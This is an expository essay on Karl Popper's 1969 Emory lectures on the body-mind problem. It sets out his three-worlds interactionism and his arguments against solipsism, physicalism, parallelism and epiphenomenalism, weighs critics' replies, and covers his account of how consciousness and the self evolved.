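# Karl Popper's Knowledge and the Body-Mind Problem: the 1969 Emory lectures

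## The lectures, the book and the rival theories of mind

*Knowledge and the Body-Mind Problem* is a short book of lectures by the philosopher Karl Popper on how the mind relates to the body. He gave them as the Kenan Lectures at Emory University in Atlanta in the spring of 1969. The subtitle, *In Defence of Interaction*, refers to his position, interactionism, which holds that mental and physical states cause changes in each other. Popper adds that the products of human thought, such as theories and arguments, also change the physical world by way of people's minds, and that consciousness evolved as a system for controlling the body.

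Popper was 66 that spring and near the end of his career at the London School of Economics. Born in Vienna, he had made his name with two books. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934), he proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation could refute it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he defended liberal democracy against Plato, Hegel and Marx. He had also already written about the mind. In *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953), subtitled "A Restatement of Interactionism", he argued that no purely physical theory of causes could account for human language.

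The lectures took 25 years to reach print. According to the bibliography *The Writings of Karl Popper* (2019), the book is based on transcripts of tape recordings. Popper revised the text extensively, so not every sentence is a reliable record of what he said in 1969, but he kept the informal language of the lectures and some of the exchanges with his audience. The contents list of the German edition, *Wissen und das Leib-Seele-Problem* (2012), includes a discussion after each of the first five lectures but not after the sixth. Popper's author's note is dated 1993. According to Dokulil (1998), a Czech review of the book, the text was prepared for the press shortly before Popper's death, with his approval. He died in September 1994, and *Knowledge and the Body-Mind Problem* (1994), edited by Mark Notturno, came out on 3 November. The German edition also contains Popper's half of a later book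 on the same subject, and its publisher ranks the two together as his third principal work.

In the first lecture Popper separates knowledge as a state of somebody's mind from knowledge as the content of books and theories. In the second he argues that such contents are autonomous, in that a theory has consequences and raises problems that its maker did not put there. The third is about how these contents could have arisen through evolution and where Popper departs from Darwin. The fourth covers human language and the ability to imagine events before they happen. In the fifth he goes through the rival theories of mind and then presents his own. The sixth is a defence of rationality and freedom, and includes a tribute to the intellectual inheritance that everyone uses but few people add to.

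### The problem and the three worlds

The body-mind problem starts from two sorts of fact about a person. Physics, chemistry and physiology describe a body with a certain weight and nerve cells that fire. The person also feels pain, makes plans and changes his mind. Everyday experience suggests that body and mind act on each other. A decayed tooth causes pain, for example, and the pain leads the person to ring the dentist. But nobody has found a pain or a plan among the things that physics describes, and it is hard to see how such a thing could move a hand. Some philosophers have therefore denied that the mind acts on the body, and others have denied that one of the two exists.

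Popper sets out his answer in terms of three worlds. World 1 contains physical bodies, states and processes. World 2 contains mental states, including conscious experience, though in the diagram he showed his audience it is labelled as dispositions to behave. World 3 contains the products of human minds, such as theories, problems and arguments, taken as objects in their own right. A printed copy of Euclid is a World 1 object, a student's grasp of a proof in it is a World 2 state, and the proof itself belongs to World 3. Ikeda (2019), in a Japanese review of the book, warns against confusing World 3 with Plato's realm of eternal Ideas, because people make World 3 and it grows as they criticise it.

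In the discussion after the fifth lecture, Popper tells his questioners that they may subdivide the three worlds as they like. He recalls a well-known logician who wanted World 3 put into axioms before anybody took it seriously, which Popper declined to do. He describes the scheme as a metaphor and a set of signposts. This is a little awkward because signposts don't cause anything, yet he goes on to make a causal claim that depends on World 3.

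### Theories that nobody can refute

The fifth lecture, which three translators put into Ukrainian as *Знання i психофiзична проблема* (2022), begins with a warning about method. Several sweeping philosophical theories eliminate the body-mind problem outright, and no observation could refute them. Many people conclude from this irrefutability that such a theory must be true. Popper thinks this inference is plainly mistaken, and he uses solipsism to show why.

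A solipsist believes that only he exists and that everything else, including other people and his own body, is his dream. If you shout at him or hit him to prove that you exist, he can reply that he is dreaming that too. Popper admits that he cannot refute solipsism, but he offers two considerations against it. The first is Bertrand Russell's story about a woman who wrote to him that she was a convinced solipsist. She had written a book with an irrefutable proof of solipsism, every publisher had rejected it, and she wanted Russell to intervene. Her complaint makes sense only if the publishers exist, though Popper points out that she could answer that the rejections were part of a bad dream. The second is that when Popper reads Shakespeare or looks at a Michelangelo, he knows that these works are far beyond anything he could make. If solipsism were true, he would be their author, which he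 thinks only a megalomaniac could believe.

Popper calls this an argument *ad hominem*. The phrase usually means an attack on a person instead of his reasoning, but Popper uses it for an appeal from one human being to another that satisfies the speaker but doesn't compel anyone to agree. The description is fair, because a determined solipsist could suppose that his dreaming self has abilities his waking self lacks. Someone who dreams a conversation often doesn't know what the other figure will say next.

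Popper treats Bishop Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, similarly. Berkeley accepted that other minds exist and denied only matter. On Popper's telling, the physical world becomes a dream that all minds have in unison, with God's help. Popper again offers no refutation, but he suggests that Berkeley, as a bishop, should have been troubled by the Christian belief that human beings are embodied and that bodily suffering is real.

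Popper argues that irrefutability cannot be a sign of truth, because the denials of these theories are just as irrefutable as the theories. No experience could refute the claim that other people exist, or the claim that they do not. Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so at least one irrefutable theory is false. He had long called irrefutability a vice in a theory, until a former student, whom he describes as somewhat pedantic, objected to the wording. He settles for saying that irrefutability should make us suspicious.

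The argument is valid, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two theories in a pair. The belief in other minds, which Popper shares, is as irrefutable as solipsism and by his rule should be equally suspect. He needs another reason to prefer it, and he offers only the *ad hominem* arguments.

Popper is less careful with Wittgenstein. The Viennese writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus told a story about a young Athenian, nicknamed Little Socrates, who claimed to be immortal and challenged people to refute him. They could try killing him, but by their own account it would then be too late to refute him. Popper says the story so impressed Wittgenstein that he wrote in the *Tractatus* that whoever lives in the present lives for ever. Popper replies that we all live in the present and shall all die. This misses Wittgenstein's point, because in that passage he takes eternity to mean timelessness, not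 endless duration.

### Physicalism and the man who argues for it

In these lectures, physicalism is the view that bodies exist and mental states do not, the reverse of Berkeley's idealism. Popper treats it as the same doctrine as materialism and radical behaviourism. He distinguishes radical behaviourism from a milder kind, in which a psychologist chooses to study behaviour and not states of consciousness. He does not object to the milder kind in this lecture. Radical behaviourists deny that conscious states exist at all. Popper grants that this theory is very convenient, since it removes many hard problems. His only objection is that it is false, because conscious states undoubtedly exist, even though they are vague and hard to describe.

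The reply he then gives is again *ad hominem*. To whom does the physicalist address his theory? If there are no minds, he cannot be hoping to convince anybody. At best he can hope that Popper's body will emit the sounds "I am convinced". And if talk of truth and falsity is itself only verbal behaviour, why go to so much trouble over it? Popper says outright that these remarks do not refute physicalism. They only explain why he has no great interest in continuing the exchange of noises. (He turns next to the claim that brains are computers, a passage that needs separate treatment.)

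A physicalist can answer this reply by saying that arguments are sounds that alter other people's brains, and that brains that respond to evidence do better than those that don't. Popper came to see that he had to meet this answer. In *Materialism Criticized*, his chapter in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977, with the neurophysiologist John Eccles), he argues for several pages with an invented physicalist who gives it. At the end he writes, "I do not claim that I have refuted materialism." He concludes only that a materialist has no right to claim the support of rational argument.

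In the same chapter, however, Popper claims that experiment refutes the radical version, though he adds that a determined opponent can always evade a refutation. One experiment comes from the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin. Three equally spaced parallel lines cut a slanting line into two equal parts, and the experimenter first checks that the subject understands the proof that the parts are equal. He then shows the subject a drawing of the lines and asks whether the two parts look equal. Nearly everyone says no. Popper thinks the simplest explanation is that people have visual experiences that differ systematically from what they know to be true. He also cites the surgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the exposed brains of conscious patients. One patient felt he was laughing with his cousins on a farm in South Africa, while knowing that he was on the operating table in Montreal.

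These cases are better than anything in the lecture because they give the physicalist something definite to explain, but I doubt they settle the matter. A device with a faulty length sensor and a correct geometry program would also report that two lines measure unequal and that they must be equal. Rubin's subjects show for certain only that two sources of information in them disagree. Each of us believes from his own case that one of the two is a conscious experience, and that was Popper's starting point in 1969.

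### Parallelism, electrons and magnets

Parallelists accept that both body and mind exist but hold that they run side by side, with neither acting on the other. Popper takes the best-known form from Spinoza, for whom thought and matter are two aspects of one thing. On this view, reality is mind from the inside and matter from the outside, just as a single piece of eggshell is concave from the inside and convex from the outside.

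Popper finds this ingenious and allows that it may be true, and that an electron may have a consciousness of its own. But he argues that, according to quantum physics, all electrons are exactly alike whatever has happened to them, so an electron's history leaves no mark on it. If its mental side runs parallel to its physical side, the past leaves no mark there either, and the electron has no memory. Its consciousness would be a series of unconnected flashes, each as short as possible. Human consciousness depends on links between moments, so whatever electrons may have is altogether different from what we call consciousness. Popper concludes that he cannot take parallelism seriously.

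The physics is somewhat too simple. Electrons all have the same mass and charge, but they can differ in their motion and the direction of their spin, which depend on their history. A parallelist might see this as a very slight form of memory.

A larger difficulty comes up in the discussion, where Popper says that many lifeless things have memory in the physical sense. Magnets do, and so apparently do crystals, which may be more brittle because of events during their formation. If parallelism is right, he says, subjective memory could appear wherever physical memory does, which is at the level of molecules at the earliest. This greatly weakens the electron argument, because a parallelist can now give up conscious electrons and say that connected experience begins where matter begins to store traces of its past, which brains do extensively.

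Popper answers that even if Spinoza was right, everything of interest would remain unexplained. We would still have to ask how the world got from the momentary state of an electron to the state of a human being, and only evolution could explain it. He infers from this that Descartes, the classic interactionist, is better than Spinoza. The first half of the answer seems right to me, but the inference does not follow, since a parallelist can also tell an evolutionary story, in which richer experience accompanies more complicated brains.

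By 1977 Popper had made the argument stronger. In the lecture he treats a consciousness of unconnected flashes as strange but possible. In *Materialism Criticized* he uses a thought experiment to deny that it would be consciousness at all. Suppose that every *p* seconds a treatment wipes out *q* seconds of a person's memory, where *p* is slightly greater than *q*, so that only stretches of *p* − *q* seconds survive. Coming round after a blank takes time, say half a second, and if *p* − *q* is shorter than that, the person never comes round. Popper thinks atoms are permanently in that condition. It is reasonable to guess that human beings need time to come round, since their brains need time to start up, but applying this to atoms assumes that any consciousness would need time too.

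The lecture also covers epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states exist but have no effect on anything physical. Popper takes it more seriously than parallelism, and his reply depends on World 3.

### The identity theory

The fifth lecture does not name the identity theory, a leading form of materialism in 1969. Identity theorists accept that pain and other mental states exist, and hold that they are brain states. In 1956 the British philosopher U. T. Place compared the case to a cloud, which is a fog to someone inside it and a white surface to someone far away, and which physics describes as a mass of water drops. Popper's question about whom the physicalist hopes to convince has no force against identity theorists, who believe as firmly as he does that people can be convinced.

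The other lectures do not seem to cover the identity theory either. Dokulil reports that Popper discusses the American philosopher W. V. Quine's version of physicalism in the first lecture and argues against reductionism in the third, but he does not mention the identity theory. Popper later classed Quine with those who repudiate mental states altogether.

In *Materialism Criticized* (1977), Popper calls the identity theory consistent and possibly true, and treats it as a "degenerate case" of parallelism, like two parallel lines at distance zero. He objects that identity theorists also accept causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The mental character of a brain process then makes no difference to survival, he argues, so natural selection cannot explain why that character evolved.

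An identity theorist can reply that if pain is a certain brain process, then pain does whatever the process does, and selection for the process is also selection for pain. Popper's objection works only if the painfulness is something more than the process, which is the point in dispute. He most needed an argument against the identity claim, but he had chosen not to attack it directly, saying that he preferred to avoid arguments about words, and referred readers to criticisms by Judith Jarvis Thomson and Saul Kripke.

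At the start of the fifth Emory lecture, Popper told the audience that his theory was testable and had passed some tests beyond all his expectations. In 1977 he wrote that it "does not seem possible to distinguish interaction from, say, the alleged identity empirically". If so, no test he had in mind in 1969 could have favoured interactionism over the identity theory.

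## World 3 and the claim that the physical world is open

Parallelists and epiphenomenalists both believe that physics could in principle explain everything that has an explanation. In the fifth Emory lecture, which appears in Ukrainian as *Взаємодiя i свiдомiсть* (2022), Popper says he is fighting this belief with his theory of World 3. He argues that theories and problems, which have no weight or location, help cause physical events. His argument starts from a distinction between two senses of "knowledge".

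### Two senses of "knowledge"

Subjective knowledge is a state of a particular person. It consists of dispositions, above all expectations, such as a cook's expectation that the milk is about to boil over. Objective knowledge is the content of a theory. In his University of Michigan lecture *Three Worlds* (1978), Popper describes this content as what a translator tries to preserve. Ikeda notes that the content is open to anyone who can understand it, and that Popper therefore calls it knowledge without a knowing subject.

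The two kinds of knowledge, thought processes and their contents, involve different relations. If we say that Faraday influenced Maxwell, we mean that reading Faraday's papers partly caused Maxwell's later thoughts, which is a relation between thought processes. If some of Einstein's thoughts contradict some of Newton's, the contradiction is between their contents, and it doesn't matter who had the thoughts or when. Contents can also follow from one another. Two thought processes cannot be incompatible in this sense, since both of them simply happened. Popper holds that truth and falsity also apply only to contents, so a true belief is a mental state whose content is true.

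Putting a thought into words also lets other people criticise it. Popper liked Edmund Burke's remark that every plan he had seen gained from the comments of people with much less understanding than its leaders. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, compared objective knowledge to honey. Bees make it, store it and eat it, and a bee usually eats honey made by other bees as well as its own. People also have to consume other people's theories to keep producing their own, but consuming a theory includes criticising it and often demolishing it.

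### How objective knowledge grows

Popper describes the growth of knowledge with a four-part scheme:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory offered as a solution, EE is error elimination, mainly through critical discussion, and P2 is the new problem that the criticism reveals. Popper applies the scheme to living things as well as to science. In his example, a species has the problem of producing offspring (P1), and its way of reproducing is a tentative solution (TT). The struggle for survival exposes a weakness in this solution (EE), because parents and offspring crowd together and threaten to suffocate one another. The species may solve this new problem (P2) by scattering its young or by forming a common economy of several organisms. Popper suggests that many-celled creatures may have arisen in the second way.

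In science, a problem (P1) usually has several tentative theories, each with its own criticism and its own new problem (P2). If P2 turns out to be P1 restated, the theory has only shifted the problem slightly. Popper therefore measures progress by how much deeper and less expected P2 is than P1. The sequence has no natural end. Ikeda explains that for Popper it begins with the problem of survival, which organisms meet with inborn expectations that may be wrong. For example, a newly hatched chick may mistake a passing cat for its mother.

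The biological example stretches the word "theory", since the species proposes nothing. But it helps with Popper's next point, about problems, because the crowding was a problem for those organisms even though none of them could have noticed it.

### Problems that nobody put there

Popper says that World 3 is autonomous, meaning that it contains things its makers did not put there and cannot change. His main example is the prime numbers. According to Gajewski's *Między światami* (2014), a Polish study of Popper's philosophy of mind, the Emory lectures credit the Babylonians with inventing the number system. They wanted a way to count and did not intend some numbers to be divisible only by 1 and themselves. But once people can count without end, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have this property, and nobody can change that.

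New questions then arise about the primes, such as whether there are infinitely many. Euclid proved that there are. If we multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors are therefore missing from the list. Euclid discovered this much as an explorer discovers a lake, and he could not have made it otherwise.

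Gajewski collects other illustrations that Popper used. A builder who doesn't want the roof to fall on him must follow laws of construction that he can discover but not alter. Haydn supposedly said, on hearing the choruses of his *Creation*, that he had not written them and could not have done so. The house is the weaker example, because a bad roof falls for purely physical reasons. Haydn's remark may only show that a composer can surprise himself.

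The primes are a good example of autonomy, but of a modest kind. The inventors of chess did not decide that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a bare king, but this follows from their rules. Gajewski objects that Popper's cases establish only the independence that any coherent system of rules has, and that nobody would ordinarily say that a theorem can cause anything. Popper needs a further argument to show that it can.

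### The argument in four steps

In the fifth lecture, after showing his diagram of the three worlds, Popper argues briefly as follows.

1. There are objective problems in World 3, such as those about prime numbers.
2. The discovery of such a problem can lead to enormous and obvious changes in World 1.
3. It does so only through a mind that grasps the problem.
4. World 1 is therefore open to World 3, with World 2 as the intermediary.

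Popper does not say here which physical changes the theory of primes had led to. A good example came in 1977, eight years after the lectures, when three researchers at MIT based a cipher on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. The cipher later protected payments over the internet.

*Three Worlds* uses the atom bomb as its example. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 and found later that year that it implied a relation between mass and energy. The physicist Paul Langevin seems to have been the first to see that turning part of an atomic nucleus into radiation would release a vast amount of energy. Physicists had to take an interest in the theory, work out its consequences and understand them before anybody could build a bomb. Popper thinks this also shows that theories are real. He says we begin by calling things real if a baby can handle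 them and put them in its mouth. Physicalists themselves extend the word to magnetic fields and X-rays because these act on such things. Theories can also affect physical things, so by the same standard they are real too.

In *Materialism Criticized* he added a case from the history of logic. Gottlob Frege had spent years on a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic. The first volume came out in 1893, and the second was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in the system. Frege's rules allowed him to form the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Frege was deeply shaken and wrote that "Arithmetic is tottering."

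Popper stresses that the inconsistency had existed for years before Russell invented a way of showing it. During that time, he says, it was not an idea in anybody's mind, and nobody's brain was in a state that disposed him to agree that the manuscript was inconsistent. Yet Frege's hand wrote those words partly because of the inconsistency. So a fact about a theory, which was neither a mental state nor a brain state, had a physical effect. The case also fits the four-part scheme, since Russell's criticism left logicians with the new problem of which classes they could safely allow.

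### The waste heat of a clock

Popper explains epiphenomenalism by comparing the mind to the heat that friction produces in a clock. The heat exists, but we can understand how the clock works without mentioning it. Epiphenomenalists think that behaviourists are wrong to deny consciousness but right to ignore it. The comparison is slightly misleading, because the heat has physical effects, such as warming the case, whereas consciousness on this view has none. Thomas Huxley, the best-known epiphenomenalist, compared the mind instead to the steam whistle of a locomotive.

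Popper's main reply follows from the four steps. If World 3 changes World 1, and does so only through minds, then minds affect World 1 and are not like waste heat. The argument is valid, but an epiphenomenalist will reject the third step. He can agree that nobody built a bomb without first understanding relativity, but add that the brain does the understanding and the experience that accompanies it contributes nothing. Popper has shown that something must come between the theory and the bomb, but not that it must be conscious.

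His other argument is from evolution. Popper asks why the mind should have evolved, and become more and more noticeable in the higher animals, if it is an epiphenomenon. He set this out more fully in *Materialism Criticized*. Natural selection, he argued, is the only known theory that explains how purposeful processes arose, and it works on physical survival. If it is to explain consciousness, consciousness must have helped animals to survive, and it can have done so only by affecting their bodies. Popper had used this argument in the lecture only as additional support, but he later called it "decisive".

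The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, who was then an epiphenomenalist about the felt qualities of experience, answered this kind of argument in his 1982 paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Darwin's theory, he argued, implies only that an evolved trait either helps survival or is a by-product of something that does. Polar bears have thick, warm coats because warmth helps them survive in the Arctic. The coats are also heavy, which slows the bears down, but selection preserved the weight because it came with the warmth. Consciousness may likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes, and it would become more noticeable as brains became more complicated.

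Jackson's reply defeats the argument as Popper stated it, though Jackson later gave up epiphenomenalism. The epiphenomenalist still has to explain why a useful brain process should produce an experience, and we have no explanation of this comparable to the physical explanation of why thick fur weighs more than thin fur. William James published a stronger evolutionary argument in 1890. Pleasure mostly goes with things that are good for us, such as eating, and pain with things that injure us, such as burns. If feelings had no effects, selection could not have produced this match, and it would be pure luck that burns hurt. Popper comes close to this argument when he suggests that we might regard pain as a warning signal, but he doesn't develop it.

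### Ink, brains and causal closure

The most serious objection to the four steps comes from the principle of causal closure. A critic can describe how the bomb came about without mentioning World 3. Ink marks on Einstein's paper reflected light into his readers' eyes. The light changed their brains, their brains moved their hands, and they wrote more papers and eventually gave orders to engineers. If each of these events had a sufficient physical cause, none of them also needed the theory itself as a cause.

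In *Three Worlds*, Popper has a materialist raise this objection, attributing the bomb to brain processes and written symbols. A dualist raises a similar one, adding conscious thoughts but seeing no need for abstract theories. Popper replies that a theory is more than the thoughts people have had about it, since relativity has consequences that did not occur to Einstein in 1905 and perhaps some that will never occur to anyone. The sequence of natural numbers is infinite, so no brain or book can contain it, yet mathematicians make discoveries about it. He compares it to a man sitting for a portrait, who does almost nothing but affects the painter by being there.

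A sitter affects a painter because light travels from his face to the painter's eye, but nothing similar travels from the number sequence to a mathematician. The mathematician has in front of him a finite set of rules and symbols, which fit into books and brains.

The Frege case has the same problem. Frege accepted Russell's proof as soon as he saw it, so his brain must already have been disposed to accept such a proof, much as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea. Popper also argues that Russell's proof could not have convinced Frege if Frege's theory had been consistent. This is true, but a consistent theory would have had different axioms, and so different marks on the page and different states in Frege's brain. The inconsistency cannot vary while everything physical stays the same, so it is hard to see how any case of this sort could show that the inconsistency has an influence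 of its own.

Popper makes another argument in his 1977 dialogue with an invented physicalist. Brains sometimes make logical mistakes, and he asks what standard makes them mistakes. The physicalist answers that natural selection and schooling have disposed people to reason in ways that proved useful. Popper asks whether logicians accept a rule because it is valid, or whether it is valid because they accept it. He adds that two systems can follow the same logic however much they differ physically, so the standards of logic are not physical properties.

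This last point supports a better argument than the one in the lecture. Relativity could have reached the physicists in German or English, in print or by word of mouth, and the outcome would have been much the same. The theory's content therefore explains the bomb better than any particular pattern of ink does. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo defended a similar idea with the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle, it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet. But just as every red thing has some definite shade, every theory that has an effect reaches people in some physical form, so someone who believes in causal closure can accept this argument.

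Part of the difficulty is that Popper uses "closed" in a different sense. In *Materialism Criticized* he calls World 1 closed if we can explain and understand it entirely in terms of physical theories. His examples are quite strong evidence against this kind of closure, because nobody could make sense of Frege's dismay without mentioning the contradiction. But they do not show that any movement of Frege's pen lacked a sufficient physical cause. To show that, Popper would have to identify a physical event, presumably in the brain, that earlier physical events did not fully cause. Quantum physics may allow events that happen partly by chance, but Popper thought that chance alone could not account for human freedom or creativity.

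According to Gajewski, Popper concentrates on arguing that the worlds interact and says little about how. Popper had a reasonable defence. People once thought that causes had to push, and then Newton introduced a force that pulls from a distance, so our sense of what can affect what is a poor guide. That answers critics who find it inconceivable that an immaterial thing could move a material one. Critics who rely on causal closure object instead that no movement is left for the immaterial thing to cause. Panafidina (2024), in *The Mind-Body Problem and World 3*, defends Popper on most points but sets this one aside as needing a separate analysis.

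### How can World 3 be both man-made and autonomous?

Other critics are willing to accept a realm of abstract objects but think Popper's version is incoherent. He distinguishes World 3 from Plato's eternal Ideas by saying that people made it and that it has a history. He also says that it contains consequences and problems that nobody has thought of. But if people made World 3, it is puzzling how most of it can consist of things that nobody made. And if there were infinitely many primes as soon as the Babylonians could count, it seems natural to say, as Plato would have, that there had always been infinitely many.

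In 1974 Popper divided World 3 into three parts. According to Panafidina, one part contains what is physically embodied, for instance in books or brains, and another contains what minds have grasped. Most of the dispute is about the third part, which Popper labelled World 3.3. It contains theories, problems and solutions that are neither embodied nor known and that people may never discover.

Panafidina reports three critics. L. J. Cohen wrote in 1980 that World 3 was an extravagant hypothesis that could hardly deal with the connections between the worlds and stay simple. Volker Gadenne, in *Is Popper's Third World Autonomous?* (2016), objects that Popper in effect makes World 3 creative, as if ideas could produce other ideas, when only people can do that. He would give up World 3.3 and keep the rest. Dmytro Sepetyi argued in 2019 for moving the other way, towards Plato.

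Panafidina's own solution is to treat the contents of World 3.3 as logical possibilities rather than as things that exist. These possibilities follow from what people have already made, and people may one day discover them. Creation then remains entirely a human activity, as Gadenne wanted, and Popper can still claim that the consequences of a theory do not depend on anybody's wishes.

This reading weakens the causal argument, although it is attractive. The first of the four steps requires problems to exist objectively, and the Frege case requires the inconsistency to have existed before 1902, because a mere possibility can't upset anyone. It seems better to say that Frege's theory existed and was inconsistent, and that only the discovery of the inconsistency was still a possibility. The inconsistency is then a property of something Frege had made, and we don't need a separate realm of undiscovered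 objects to contain it. The same account would make sense of the primes, although Popper would have to give up some of his grander descriptions of World 3.

*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes a related criticism about the role of the thinker. Popper wanted knowledge to be independent of anybody's state of mind, but on his own account it grows only because people criticise it. The paper argues that he never combined these two ideas, and that by insisting on the autonomy of knowledge he played down critical activity, the most interesting part of his philosophy.

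At Emory, Popper might have answered these critics by saying that they took the scheme too seriously. When a questioner wanted a fourth level for skills such as playing the violin, he called the three worlds signposts and declined to put them into axioms. He said that the rules of a skill belong to World 3 so long as people can learn them, even if nobody can formulate them. Once a person has mastered the rules, they are also present in World 2 as a disposition. A child learns grammar in this way without knowing it as explicit rules. Popper admitted that counting things twice was unpopular with philosophers, and said that three was simply a useful number of worlds.

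By 1978 he went much further, saying in *Three Worlds* that theories are "real in a sense very much like" the sense in which a physicalist would call physical forces real. His argument against causal closure needs this stronger claim, because a signpost that only helps us see how things are related gives no reason to think that physics leaves anything out.

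## How consciousness evolved and how it controls the body

If theories change the physical world only through minds, Popper needs to explain where minds came from. His explanation is emergent evolution, his view that evolution produces new kinds of structure that act back on those they arose from. Panafidina's study of Popper's view of human beings, *Проблема людини у фiлософiї К.Поппера* (2025), lists the main steps as life, consciousness, the human brain and mind, the higher forms of language, and World 3. Popper thought that we can often explain such a novelty once it exists, but that nobody could have predicted it.

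### The woodpecker's new taste

Popper accepted natural selection but added that a change in behaviour can come first and affect which mutations are useful. In the discussion after the fifth lecture he uses the example of the woodpecker. He supposes that its ancestors met a problem and responded by changing their taste in food. Once a bird prefers insects that live in wood, a mutation that gives it a stronger beak is useful, where before it might have been a nuisance.

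Popper corrected a questioner who took this to mean that behaviour comes first and mutations follow. Mutations happen all the time, he said, and can have any effect. Only their selection follows the behaviour. This separates Popper from Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on what they acquire by effort. When woodpeckers hammer at trees, chicks that happen to have strong beaks gain an advantage, but the hammering doesn't cause chicks to be born with stronger beaks.

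The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin had made a similar proposal in 1896. There is a good example in human history. Europeans kept cattle and used their milk for thousands of years before most adults could digest it fresh. Dairying made the mutation for digesting milk valuable, and it then spread.

Popper says that a change of taste can have two outcomes. Mutations may make the new taste hereditary, perhaps by altering the brain, and the animal becomes a specialist that is very well adapted but may not survive a sudden change in its surroundings. Or the species may gain a wider range of possible behaviour without any genetic change, which helps it survive sudden changes in its surroundings. He thinks human beings went the second way. The capacity for language seems to be inherited, but hardly any human tool is. An Inuit kayak is highly specialised, yet each generation has to learn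 how to build one.

### From blinking to imagination

All higher animals have a hierarchy of controls. Some regulate heartbeat, breathing and balance, and others growth and the healing of wounds. Animals that move about also have a central control of movement, which seems to be the highest. Popper conjectures that mental states belong to this central control and make it more plastic. Blinking when something suddenly comes close to your eyes is under rigid control, because only one response is possible. Plastic control allows a wide range of responses, and feedback from the controlled system changes the controller.

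Popper starts with an animal that explores its surroundings for food and has eyes or feelers that alert it to dangers and opportunities. Its sense organs already interpret what reaches them by sorting it into good and bad for the animal. But the sorting depends on inherited anatomy, so it is fairly rigid and goes wrong in unusual situations. Insects, for example, beat against a window pane because their way of interpreting light evolved before there was any glass.

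Popper guesses that some animals came to have vague feelings of expecting something good or bad, along with a first impulse to advance or withdraw. These feelings later became pleasure and pain. They gave the animal a way of interpreting its situation beyond what its sense organs provide. In an unfamiliar place, it might waver between courage and fear, and its nerves might meanwhile begin to prepare a movement without carrying it out. Popper calls this the decisive step because the animal could now try out a movement without the risk of making it.

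To choose between possible movements, the animal needs imagination to give it some idea of what each would lead to. It shrinks back from an imagined bad result, or accepts a good one and acts. When a questioner suggested that the function of consciousness is to consider alternatives, Popper agreed. He added that imagination need not consist of pictures, since blind people manage very well without them, and that a feeling of success or failure is enough.

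Popper holds that consciousness controls the body somewhat as a driver controls a car, and that the body affects consciousness in return. A hungry animal looks around for food, while a frightened or wounded one looks for ways to escape. The animal's bodily state changes what it expects, which in turn changes what it does. Popper identifies body-mind interaction with this feedback between the controller and what it controls.

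Pain fits the theory better than it first appears to. If you touch a hot stove, a reflex, which is a form of rigid control, pulls your hand away before you feel anything. The pain comes too late to prevent the burn, but it contributes to plastic control by stopping you from using the hand while it heals and making you careful near stoves.

Popper admitted that all this was terribly speculative and that we know nothing about the lower levels of consciousness. The idea that animals rehearse actions before taking them has since gained some support. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish of the University of Minnesota recorded the activity of rat brain cells that each normally fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the cells for places along one arm fired, then those for the other arm, although the rat had not moved. That looks very much like trying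 out a route before taking it. But the recordings cannot show whether the rat experienced anything, and Popper doesn't explain why rehearsal must involve feeling.

### What language adds

Popper thinks that higher animals are conscious but that only people reach full consciousness, and he attributes the difference to language. His teacher Karl Bühler, a psychologist in Vienna, distinguished three functions of language, and Popper added a fourth. *Materialism Criticized* ranks them from lowest to highest. The first is expression, in which an outward sign shows an inner state, as a cry shows pain. The second is signalling, in which the sign sets off a response in others, as a bird's alarm call makes other birds take flight. The third is description, which can be true or false. The fourth is argument, which can be valid or invalid. Each function presupposes the ones below it, so an engineer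 who argues that a bridge is unsafe is also describing the bridge, alerting his listeners and expressing his alarm.

Popper claims that physicalists can account only for expression and signalling, because they treat speech as an effect of one body's state and a cause of another body's behaviour. This would leave them unable to distinguish rational argument from propaganda or verbal intimidation. However, the line between signalling and description is less sharp than this claim requires. Popper allows that bees may describe, since their dances convey where food is, though he notes that bees don't seem to lie. But a dance can be wrong without being a lie, for instance if somebody has moved the food. A physicalist can explain the error by saying that the dance evolved because it usually led bees to food, and that this time it doesn't, but the validity of an argument is much harder to explain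 in this way.

Description matters for the self because it lets people talk about what is not in front of them, including their own past. Popper says animals have memories, but that as far as we know these only change how they act. A dog may avoid a man who once kicked it, yet not think of itself as having a past. A person can tell the story of his life, and other people can use argument to dispute it.

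### Five theses about the self

Popper sums up his theory of full consciousness, which for this purpose he equates with the self, in five theses.

1. Full consciousness is anchored in World 3. It consists mainly of thought processes, every thought has a content, and contents belong to World 3.
2. Nobody can be a self without an intuitive grasp of certain theories. They concern space and time, physical bodies, other people, one's own body as something that lasts, and the regular alternation of sleep and waking. Together they enable a person to see himself from outside, which takes descriptive language.
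3. It makes sense to ask where the self acts on the brain, and the answer is the speech centre.
4. The self has plastic control over some of our movements, and the movements it controls in this way are human actions.
5. The self is not the highest control, because the theories of World 3 control it in turn. This control is also plastic, so we can change the theories.

The first thesis depends heavily on the word "full". Popper says we reach the highest state of consciousness when we try to put our thoughts into statements and arguments. But a person in severe pain may be as vividly conscious as anyone can be without doing this. The thesis is more plausible as a claim about self-awareness than about consciousness in general.

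On the second thesis, Popper adds that some of the theories are partly inborn. Animals avoid bumping into rocks, so they probably inherit an expectation of solid bodies. Animals and plants have inner clocks too, but Popper thinks no animal inherits a theory of time that includes its own past. A child therefore has to learn to be a self. According to Panafidina, he answered both yes and no to the question of whether a newborn baby is a self. The baby feels pain and pleasure, but it is not yet a person responsible for its actions.

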